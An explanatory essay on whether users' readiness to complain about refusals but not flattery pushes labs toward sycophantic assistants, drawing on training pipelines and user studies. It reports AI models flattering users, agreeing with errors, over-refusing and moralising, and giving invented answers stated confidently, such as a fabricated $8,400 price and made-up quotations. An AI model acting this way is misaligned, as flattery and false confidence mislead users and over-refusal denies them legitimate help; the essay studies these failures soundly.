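# Asymmetric complaint costs and the training of AI assistants

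## Conspicuous failures, quiet failures and how an assistant's behaviour is set

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The laboratories that build them also shape how readily they refuse, how much they hedge and what they do when a user is wrong. One persistent fault is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It includes both flattery and unwarranted agreement. One possible explanation is that users tend to complain about rude or useless replies but have little reason to complain about flattering ones. If laboratories fix what people complain about, they will fix rudeness and needless refusals sooner than flattery, and their assistants may grow more agreeable without anyone deciding that they should.

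Suppose a user pastes in a business plan for a coffee kiosk and asks an assistant for feedback. The plan needs 400 sales a day on a street where perhaps 600 people walk past, and it leaves out wages. One bad reply would call the plan idiotic. Another would decline to comment on financial decisions and suggest a professional adviser. A third would call the plan thorough and exciting and wish the user luck with the lease. The user would probably be less likely to report the third reply than the other two.

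The user would probably complain about the insult, possibly about the refusal, and hardly ever about the praise. They can see that a reply is abusive or contains no feedback without knowing anything about coffee. But to see what is wrong with the praise, they would have to know that the plan is weak, which is what they were asking. The praise is also the reply most likely to cost them their savings.

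Insults, needless refusals and lectures are conspicuous failures, which the user can recognise in the reply itself. Undeserved praise and agreement with a mistake are quiet failures, which the user is unlikely to recognise at the time. Many refusals are right, so the fault is over-refusal, which means declining, or heavily hedging, a request that the assistant could safely answer. Lecturing is a related fault. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has an example similar to the kiosk. A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if the reply opens with ethical questions instead of the plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the test report released with that model, uses "wet blanket" for the wider group of discouraging, dismissive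 or moralising replies.

How visible a failure is depends on the reader as much as on the reply. Flattery can be obvious enough for many users to notice, as it was in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days in April 2025. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives an obvious example of false agreement, in which a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and a model agrees and adds a compliment. Most adults would catch that error, but most would miss the same behaviour if the question were about a drug dosage or a tax threshold. The paper treats agreement and praise as separate behaviours, which matters for complaints because readers can see that a reply contains praise, whereas false agreement looks the same as correct agreement.

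Not all quiet failures are flattering. While reviewing Sonnet 5's training, Anthropic found a request for the price of three water heaters, with an instruction to reply with only the dollar figure. The model had no way to look up the catalogue. Its working notes went through several guesses, included the phrase "pure speculation", and ended at $8,400, which became the whole reply. Anyone reading it would see an ordinary price. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. Over-refusal can also be quiet, because a user cannot easily object when the useful half of an answer is missing. If complaints do steer laboratories, invented figures and silent omissions should persist along with flattery, a prediction that can be checked.

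Researchers were slow to ask how often people notice sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the ways of measuring it, which range from putting a persona in the prompt to asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. A high sycophancy score is therefore evidence that a model gives way, but not that people fail to notice. Batzner and colleagues also point out that persona tests can confuse sycophancy with personalisation. For example, an assistant may adjust its answer for a doctoral student without flattering them.

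### From raw model to released product

Laboratories shape an assistant's manners through training rather than writing them line by line. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a business plan but will not reliably criticise one. The training that follows is called post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it in unusually concrete terms.

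Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The laboratory collects example replies, some written by people and some by existing models, and trains the new model to imitate them. The model will tend to respond to a weak plan as the examples do, whether with tactful criticism or with "Great idea!" User complaints don't directly affect training at this stage, though the staff who choose the examples may well have recent complaints in mind.

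Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the laboratory's software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which bear on whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and popular with users. In the simplest version the total is a weighted sum,

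$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n,$$

where each $r_i$ is one signal's score for the reply and each $w_i$ is the weight that the laboratory gives it.

A made-up example shows how the weights can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a signal for accuracy and judgement gives a candid reply to the kiosk owner 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal for user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on judgement and 0.2 on approval, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. This happens whenever user approval carries more than a third of the weight.

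The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that the laboratory trains to predict how well a reply would rate. It is trained on preference data, which record which of two or more replies a human or AI rater judged better. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant on the preference data directly. Anthropic engages workers through data-work platforms to choose between replies, among other jobs, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* lists human preference data among Google's post-training material.

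These judgements differ from complaints. A rater shown two replies has to pick one, so a fault cannot drop out of the data just because nobody bothered to report it. Raters who pick the flattering reply do so because they like it or believe it. By contrast, a ChatGPT user can ignore the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and presumably most users do most of the time. OpenAI has used thumbs data as a reward signal, so training is directly affected by both the complaints users make and the warranted ones they never make.

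Other laboratories use variations of the same approach. Anthropic has described training Claude first on documents in the spirit of its constitution, which sets out the values it wants Claude to have, then on example answers to difficult questions, and finally with reinforcement learning in varied environments. Google (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to keep its models within its content policies.

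A laboratory can also change behaviour without retraining, through the system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation that users do not normally see. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did with no system prompt. This is the quickest way for a laboratory to respond to a surge of complaints, since adding a line against flattery or lecturing takes far less time than training a new version.

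Developers test a model before releasing it. Offline evaluations run the model on stored sets of prompts, without live users. Safety evaluations can block a launch; at OpenAI in 2025 these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experienced OpenAI staff also talk to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Anthropic gives early versions to pilot users inside and outside the company, so complaints enter the process again at this stage. With Sonnet 5, Anthropic's internal users brought up over-refusal, preachiness and a cooler tone in personal conversations.

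The last test before a full launch is usually an A/B test, in which the laboratory gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The usage figures reflect the departure of users who find the assistant rude, even if they never rate it, but undeserved praise that brings users back also registers as a success.

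The laboratory weighs all this and decides whether to launch. After a launch, it monitors early use and feedback. If the problems look serious enough, it can withdraw the new version and restore an earlier one, which is called a rollback.

The behavioural target is the behaviour the laboratory wants the whole process to produce. A document may state it, or the training rewards and release tests may only imply it. The stated and implied targets can differ. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, already discouraged sycophancy at a time when, by OpenAI's own account, none of its release tests tracked it. Complaints also affect the written target, since OpenAI lists public feedback among the regular causes of revisions to the Spec.

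*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that sycophancy mostly enters models before preference training, the stage where one might expect human approval to introduce it. The study used three small open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. It tested whether each copy abandons a correct answer under pushback, whether it sides with opinions the user has just voiced, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. SmolLM3's sycophancy score on the advice test rose from 41.2% after pre-training to 76.6% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine pairings of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But another of the models, OLMo 3, sided with the user's opinion 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5%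 in its final version, which had gone through a further round of reinforcement learning.

A team at Google DeepMind reached a similar view of Gemini, whose safety-relevant properties seem to come mostly from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, but warned against extending the finding to other model families. If it does extend to sycophancy in commercial assistants, complaints would have to affect behaviour mainly through the people who choose examples and approve releases, and less through reward calculations. The open models leave some doubt about this because their later training used preference pairs and, in two cases, automatically checkable tasks, so Yang and colleagues could not observe what thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product would have added.

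### The chain from complaint to behaviour

A failure's complaint cost is the harm it does to the laboratory through bad ratings, cancellations, public criticism, lawsuits or regulation. The hypothesis is that conspicuous failures have a higher complaint cost than quiet ones, and that this difference pushes laboratories towards agreeable assistants. It depends on four claims, any of which could be false.

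1. Users notice quiet failures less often than conspicuous ones. Perhaps they don't; people may see through flattery better than they let on.
2. When users do notice a quiet failure, they report it less often. Someone who spots flattery may shrug it off or even enjoy it. But they may also feel cheated, and make more noise than someone who merely met a refusal.
3. Reports influence training or release decisions. A laboratory might discount them, or trust its own tests more.
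4. The result is a more agreeable assistant. Pressure against insults and refusals might instead produce a polite assistant that still mentions the missing wages.

The hypothesis can hold without one of its first two claims, provided the other is strong enough. This is because the laboratory is affected by the reporting rate, the share of failures of one kind that lead to a complaint, and that rate falls if fewer users notice a failure or if fewer of those who notice complain. The hypothesis needs both the third and the fourth claims.

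Removing insults doesn't require adding flattery, so the fourth step needs a further assumption, that training has trouble separating candour from coldness. Sonnet 5's results offer a little support for this. The model scored better than its predecessor on sycophancy and slightly worse on "wet blanket" replies, and Anthropic thinks the two changes may be linked. If they trade off against each other, complaints about preachy, discouraging replies would push a laboratory towards sycophancy.

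The same model fits the third claim poorly, however. Pilot users complained of preachiness and a cool tone, but Anthropic still released a less sycophantic model. Anthropic had measured sycophancy without relying on complaints. It ran about 2,900 simulated sessions per model, which another model scored for excessive praise and validation of bad ideas, among several dozen other things. By the same scoring, over-refusal was roughly level with the previous version, although pilot users had complained about it. This is one release by one company, and pilot users are not the general public, but it suggests that a laboratory can correct for missing complaints if it looks for the failures itself.

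Complaints would matter much less under either of two other explanations. People may simply prefer agreement, in which case ratings and usage would favour a sycophantic assistant even if every user reported every fault they noticed. Or the delayed consequences of flattery may outweigh early complaints, eventually giving the laboratory an incentive to discourage it. The lawsuits against OpenAI that Yang and colleagues mention, which followed cases of reinforced delusion and suicide, might have this effect.

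## Which failures users notice

Economists classify goods by how much the buyer can find out about them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. The usual examples are repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unfamiliar city.

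If a mechanic replaces a whole engine that needed only a small adjustment, the owner can see that the problem has gone but cannot tell that the repair was excessive, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), customers can judge whether a service was sufficient but not whether it was necessary. A dishonest expert therefore does better to do too much than too little, because customers notice when the problem remains. There is some evidence that experts behave this way. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. Chiu and Karni mention a field experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers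 who seemed not to know the route.

When an assistant refuses a request, the user knows at once that their problem is still unsolved and can complain within a minute, whether or not the refusal was right.

Bad advice that agrees with the user is harder to classify, because the category depends on the question. If an assistant approves a faulty spreadsheet formula, the totals will probably look wrong by the afternoon, so the advice is an experience good. The kiosk owner will also find out, but only months later, and may well blame the weather or the coffee. When an assistant wrongly tells someone they have nothing to apologise for, the advice is fully a credence good, because they may never find out it was wrong. Even if the friend stops calling, they can't tell what an apology would have done.

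Like the customers of dishonest mechanics, chatbot users reward and punish the part of a service that they can judge, which is mostly whether an answer came at all and how pleasant it was to read. The comparison has limits, though. The mechanic knows that the old engine was fine and earns more by replacing it, whereas a flattering model need not be withholding a more honest opinion, and a company that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra for a compliment. Second opinions are also easier to get, since a user can paste the same plan into another chatbot, while Chiu and Karni's customers bear a search cost and then wait in a queue.

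### Advice about a quarrel

The studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed measured how models behave but not how people perceive them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and they chose to study personal conflicts, where the user is least able to check the advice. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

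The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants each imagined being in one of four such disputes and read a single reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Everyone then rated the advice, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

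Affirming replies made participants see themselves as more in the right in the quarrel, by 2.04 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.53 in the other. Among participants who discussed their own conflict, the difference was 1.04. Affirming replies also made participants less willing to make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an affirming one.

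They also rated the quality of the affirming advice 9 to 15% higher and said they were more likely to come back with similar questions, by 13% in the live chats. Their trust in the model's competence and integrity rose by 6 to 9% in the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair". In an earlier version under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever model they had talked to. If a sycophantic model seems as fair as a non-sycophantic one, users have little reason to complain about bias.

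Being wary of chatbots in general didn't make people harder to sway. In one experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

These ratings compare approval only with disapproval, though, because none of the experiments had a neutral condition. For the live chats, the researchers instructed one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so people's preference for the approving model is unsurprising. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right, and for them the disapproving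 model gave the bad advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence because the forum's verdict gives some standard of who was wrong, and participants preferred the affirming reply there too. Cheng and colleagues say that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant can mislead someone about a quarrel just by not objecting.

### Where approval stops rising

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, did include an ordinary assistant. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The baseline version had no special instructions about its manner. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, to remain respectful, and to hold its position unless the user produced new evidence or a good argument. The soft-sycophantic version looked for what was reasonable in the user's view and criticised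 very gently. The hard-sycophantic version put agreement first even when the facts contradicted the user.

All four versions scored between 53% and 54% on a general-knowledge test in which no user voiced an opinion. They behaved differently when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people to discuss three policy questions (content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics) with one version of the assistant. Participants rated the assistant afterwards on five-point scales. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong pair of headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with one version's feedback. The table shows the ratings from the policy discussions beside two of the benchmark results.

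| Version | Accuracy after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of the same conflict | Respect rating, compared with objective | Satisfaction rating, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants marked down candour, but they neither rewarded nor penalised extreme agreement. The baseline version was 22 percentage points less accurate under pressure than the objective one but got clearly better ratings, including for trust (4.26 against 3.73). Participants rated the hard-sycophantic version about the same as the baseline, although it was another 51 points less accurate.

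Whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no correct answer, so participants in the discussions had little chance to catch the hard-sycophantic version in a plain error. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and they acknowledge that this leaves open whether people would prefer an assistant they had seen get things wrong. Their prompts also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree. The biggest gap was in respect, so tone was quite likely part of the problem, even though the objective version was instructed to be respectful.

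The objective version, which was less popular, didn't do its users much measurable good either. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. They lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, but the test across all four versions fell just short of significance after correction for the number of outcomes. People who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words to their emails, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the finished emails. The tasks were short and fairly easy, and candid feedback might matter more for something like a business plan.

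A much larger experiment in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found a similar plateau. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot whose prompt imitated consumer products. For others, the chatbot had an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning, and for the rest they had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already slanted, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

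Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again for a later conversation. That choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of them. These differences are tiny, and the difference in choice is statistically weak, but they give no sign that people want more flattery than they already get.

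Participants' decisions suggest that people may discount flattery without identifying particular replies as flattering. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did with no chat. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected them to move apart. The more sycophantic chatbot nearly eliminated the effect. Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect some sycophancy and discount it, but that more than they are used to still sways them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. If they are right, experienced users have in a sense noticed sycophancy as a general tendency, but people who routinely discount praise are unlikely to report each instance.

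This seems at odds with the harm that Cheng and colleagues found, but the two studies made different comparisons. Everyone in Cheng and colleagues' study received advice, so the results can't show what people would have thought of the quarrel without it. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that received no advice, and they found that an ordinary, moderately sycophantic chatbot still mentioned enough on the other side to be useful.

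If ratings behave as they did in these two studies, a laboratory would get lower ratings for making its assistant much more candid but wouldn't get higher ones for making it more flattering. That would give laboratories a reason to leave their assistants as they are, which is a weaker pressure than the hypothesized steady push towards agreeable assistants. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their sixty standard opening messages to 102 other models. Every model gave more support than opposition to the user's leaning, with no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

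### Flattery that users miss, enjoy or resent

Users may rate a flattering reply highly whether or not they notice the flattery. Some miss it, some notice and enjoy it, and others notice and resent it. A laboratory is likely to get complaints only from the last group, so it matters how common each reaction is and what causes it.

The most direct evidence that people miss sycophancy comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), in which novices debugged machine-learning programs with an assistant's help. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced the novices' misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much, and they did poorly on the task. Most participants indicated that they hadn't noticed the sycophancy. This supports the first step of the argument, at least for people who don't know enough to check the advice. The experiment didn't test how often the same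 people would notice a needless refusal, though a refusal is hard to overlook.

Whether people notice sycophancy seems to depend a good deal on tone. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, independently varied whether the model paid compliments and whether it shifted its stance towards the user's. People found a complimentary model less authentic and trusted it less when it shifted its stance, but they found a neutral-sounding model more authentic and trusted it more when it did the same. The compliments apparently made people notice the agreement. Obvious flattery doesn't always reduce trust, since people trusted the hard-sycophantic version in Naveed and Fain's study no less than the baseline. Sun's result is still a problem for any laboratory that relies on complaints, because users who object to flattery will mostly object to the compliments. If the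 laboratory then removes the compliments and leaves the agreement, people may trust the assistant more even though it is no more accurate.

People who catch an assistant agreeing too readily often have to work at it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users had got tired of replies that open with "Perfect" or "Excellent". Others relied on what they already knew. One, who was using ChatGPT for a startup, fed it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it backed all of them. Others compared its answers with those of another chatbot, a search engine or a book, or noticed that it gave the opposite answer when they rephrased the question.

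Of these methods, only spotting the stock praise works on a single reply. The others involve checking the reply against something else, which requires either knowledge or some prior suspicion. Several users said that Claude or Gemini had criticised work that ChatGPT praised, so another chatbot can be a useful check, but it isn't an independent one if they all tend to favour the user. The Reddit study also can't show how many people miss flattery, because Noshin and colleagues found their material by searching for words related to sycophancy, which selects people who had already noticed something.

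Some users who notice flattery don't want it to stop. The title of Caddy's 2026 TechRadar article, *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, comes from one such user. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought out affirming replies. An assistant that comforts someone who wants comfort isn't obviously failing them. But the same affirmation becomes a problem when that person asks whether to stop their medication or cut off their family.

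In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on health and relationships. In the free-text answers, one participant called chatbots "pandering", another called them "too pro-me", and a third wrote that they tend to act as a "yes man". Others valued the validation, often because nobody around them offered any. One non-binary, transgender participant explained that affirmation about identifying as a trans man was hard to find even within the LGBTQ community. Some participants described chatbots as neutral or unbiased, including a lesbian in a rural, religious area who thought a chatbot would judge her less than her neighbours would.

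The same person can have both reactions. Two of the three participants who used the phrases about pandering also valued a chatbot as an affirming place to vent. Resentment may therefore depend as much on the occasion as on the user. Someone venting after a bad day might welcome agreement that would annoy them in a review of their work. If so, a laboratory that counts complaints will hear about flattery mainly from people who wanted a straight answer and knew enough to tell that they hadn't got one.

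Even users who resent sycophancy often don't report it to the lab. Many of the Reddit users dealt with the problem themselves, by giving ChatGPT a sterner persona or rewording their questions. Hobbs and colleagues' LGBTQ+ participants were on average 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation, and some of them gave sycophancy as a reason for staying away. The comparison group had only 13 people and the margin of error just includes zero, so the gap may not be real. But it is plausible that people would avoid an assistant that always agrees, and the lab would get no complaint from them.

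## What users complain about, by the numbers

Users of AI assistants complain more often about refusals than about sycophancy, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. The widest gap comes from a late-2025 survey in which Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*) asked users of seven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to describe the most frustrating limitation of AI chat models in their own words. Of the 170 answers, 38 were about hallucination (invented facts or sources), 26 were about censorship (including over-refusals and blocked creative work), and only 5 were about sycophancy. Sycophancy ranked last among the ten most common themes, behind slow replies, message limits and long-windedness.

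Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 170 answers, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 11% to 21% for censorship and from 1% to 7% for sycophancy. A bigger worry is that the researchers sorted the answers themselves and didn't check whether two people would sort them the same way. They call the results "rough salience indicators". For example, they may have counted a complaint about replies that open with "Great question!" among the 13 about verbosity, since that theme covered excessive preambles. Even if all 13 were really about flattery, sycophancy would have 18 complaints, still fewer than the 26 about censorship.

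The survey recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Among respondents who gave their details, half were software developers or students and four in five used an assistant daily. This could bias the result in either direction. Such people may run into more refusals than most, because they ask about things like computer security, but they are probably better at spotting when an assistant agrees with a mistake. The question probably reduced the number of complaints about sycophancy, because it asked for the most frustrating limitation and a user who found flattery mildly annoying would have named something else.

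A much larger set of interviews produced almost no gap. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked 80,508 Claude users in December 2025 whether AI could develop in ways that went against what they valued. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one person's answer could count in several.

| Concern | Awan and colleagues, share of answers | Anthropic, share of people |
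|---|---|---|
| Hallucination or unreliability | 22.4% | 26.7% |
| Censorship or overrestriction | 15.3% | 11.7% |
| Sycophancy | 2.9% | 10.8% |

The interviews are serious evidence against the idea that users hardly care about sycophancy. But interviewees were describing worries, which can come from reading a news story about a chatbot that encouraged delusions, whereas a complaint usually starts with a particular bad reply. We would expect this difference between the two results if, as Conlon and Schwardmann propose, users know about sycophancy as a general tendency but don't recognize individual cases. The difference could also come simply from letting people name more than one concern.

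### App reviews and forum posts

App reviews are closer to the complaints that a company receives, because nobody has asked the reviewer a question. In *What Users Value and Critique*, Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) collected 894,000 Google Play reviews that discussed the AI features of 292 apps. A language model summarized each review in phrases of up to three words, and clustering software grouped the 98,164 distinct negative phrases into 15 topics. Faulty scanners came first, followed by prices and paywalls. Censorship came last by number of phrases (2,068) and fourteenth by number of reviews (19,582). None of the topics was about flattery or excessive agreement.

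Some reviewers may still have complained about flattery. The software put every phrase into one of 15 groups, so it would have counted a rare complaint under a larger group such as "answer quality". Many of the apps were also document scanners or homework helpers, which have few occasions to flatter anyone or to refuse. The low rank of censorship is therefore weak evidence about general assistants, and no evidence that refusals dominate complaints everywhere. The reviews do show that people complain about failures they can see, such as a scanner that can't read an equation.

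In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied five companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, looking at both what reviewers mentioned and what was wrong with the apps themselves. They went through each app by hand and recorded 187 instances of two kinds of manipulative design. One kind withholds or distorts information, for example about what a subscription includes, and the other arranges on-screen choices to steer users, often towards paying. They also recorded 65 performance problems, such as crashes and badly drawn hands.

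They then searched 4,432 negative Google Play reviews for the same faults. For each app and each type of fault, they took the 20 reviews that most resembled a written description of the fault and counted how many were actually about it. On average, 13.6 of the 20 were about performance problems, compared with 5.5 and 6.2 for the two kinds of manipulation. Manipulative design was nearly three times as common as performance problems in the inspection, but it was much harder to find in the reviews.

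Rauh and colleagues attribute this partly to deception itself, since people who don't notice a trick can't complain about it. They also blame their search descriptions, which used terms like "choice architecture" that no ordinary reviewer would write. A sample of 20 can't give a true complaint rate either, and the inspectors were looking for manipulation. Still, this is one of the few studies to compare faults with complaints for the same products, and the result is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The reviews also contained more praise than criticism of the apps' humanlike behaviour, such as characters that seem to have feelings. That behaviour resembles flattery more than a hidden price does.

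Figures from forum studies look like complaint rates but aren't. In their study of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 9.96% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. However, their 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "conversation", so much of what they collected probably had nothing to do with flattery. They made the estimates by counting words from set lists, which can easily miss sarcasm. The study period also included the uproar over GPT-5's cooler manner, which may have made people unusually willing to defend a warm assistant. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, a related 2026 study, warns that Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more familiar with technology than the general public.

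Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, gathered 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They didn't select posts for mentioning sycophancy, and they found that users most often reported problems with reliability. But their software had to sort every problem into one of seven categories from a US government framework for AI risk. These include safety, fairness and privacy, but none is specifically for flattery or needless refusals. A complaint that ChatGPT had praised a hopeless business plan would probably have been counted as a reliability problem, if it was counted at all.

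### How many failures lie behind each complaint

Even a perfect count of complaints would leave out how often each failure happens. If assistants refused needlessly far more often than they flattered, refusals would draw more complaints even from users who noticed and reported both equally. For a given kind of failure $i$, the number of complaints is

$$C_i = N f_i n_i r_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $f_i$ is the share of them that contain the failure, $n_i$ is the share of those failures that users notice, and $r_i$ is the share of noticed failures that they report. The reporting rate is $n_i r_i$. Dividing the complaints about refusals (R) by those about sycophancy (S) gives

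$$\frac{C_R}{C_S} = \frac{f_R}{f_S} \times \frac{n_R r_R}{n_S r_S}.$$

Under the hypothesis, the last fraction is greater than 1. If we use the answers to Awan and colleagues' survey in place of complaints, the left side is 26/5, or 5.2. Refusals would then have the higher reporting rate if they happened less than 5.2 times as often as sycophancy.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for three models on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. Beam, the open-weight model the report documents, refused 2.3% of the prompts, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of those refusals were surely right, so the rate of over-refusal is lower. But users complain about justified refusals too, so it is fair to compare the total with complaints about censorship.

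The best figure for sycophancy comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), based on a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations, and in 25% of the ones about relationships. Sycophantic personal guidance therefore appeared in about 0.54% of all the conversations (6% × 9%). Anthropic didn't grade the other 94%, where people presumably also ask for opinions on their essays, code and business plans.

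The comparison depends heavily on how common sycophancy is outside personal guidance, which has not been measured. If there were none, and assistants refused at the highest of the three rates, refusals would be eight times as common as sycophancy, and a refusal would be 0.65 times as likely as a sycophantic response to lead to a complaint. If 9% of all conversations were sycophantic and assistants refused at the lowest rate, a refusal would be 20 times as likely to lead to one.

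But the low end of that range is hard to believe. Sycophancy could have the higher reporting rate only if it occurred in fewer than 0.83% of conversations, even assuming the highest refusal rate. Personal guidance already accounts for 0.54%, so the assistant could flatter users in only about one in 300 of the remaining conversations. On the survey's figures, refusals probably have the higher reporting rate.

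The interviews don't support the same conclusion, because concerns about overrestriction outnumbered concerns about sycophancy by only 1.08 to 1. At that ratio, the break-even point rises to between 2.1% and 4.0% of conversations, depending on the refusal rate, and the true rate of sycophancy could easily be above or below it.

The failure rates are also a poor match for the complaints. The refusal rates are per prompt, while the sycophancy rates are per conversation, and a conversation may give an assistant several chances to refuse. None of the four sets of measurements is for ChatGPT, which most of Awan and colleagues' respondents used. The rates also change from one release to the next. For instance, Anthropic found more over-refusal in Claude Sonnet 5 than in the model before it on a set of coding tests related to computer security. A proper comparison would need failure rates and complaints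 for the same assistant in the same month, which a laboratory could produce from its own records.

### Why people report invented facts

Hallucination doesn't fit easily with a simple version of the hypothesis. It is a quiet failure, because an invented citation looks just like a real one, but it is the top complaint in both the survey and the interviews. That may just be because it is very common, which the counts can't rule out. But people clearly do find out about it. In Anthropic's interviews, 37% described unreliability as a harm at some point, and 79% of those people had seen it for themselves, as had nearly half of the lawyers.

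A case discussed in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) suggests why a chatbot's flattery can be harder to prove than its inventions. A writer named Guinzburg asked ChatGPT which pieces to show a literary agent and got vague praise. When Guinzburg grew suspicious, ChatGPT complimented particular lines, which Guinzburg hadn't written. Guinzburg could compare the quotations with the original text but had nothing to compare the praise with.

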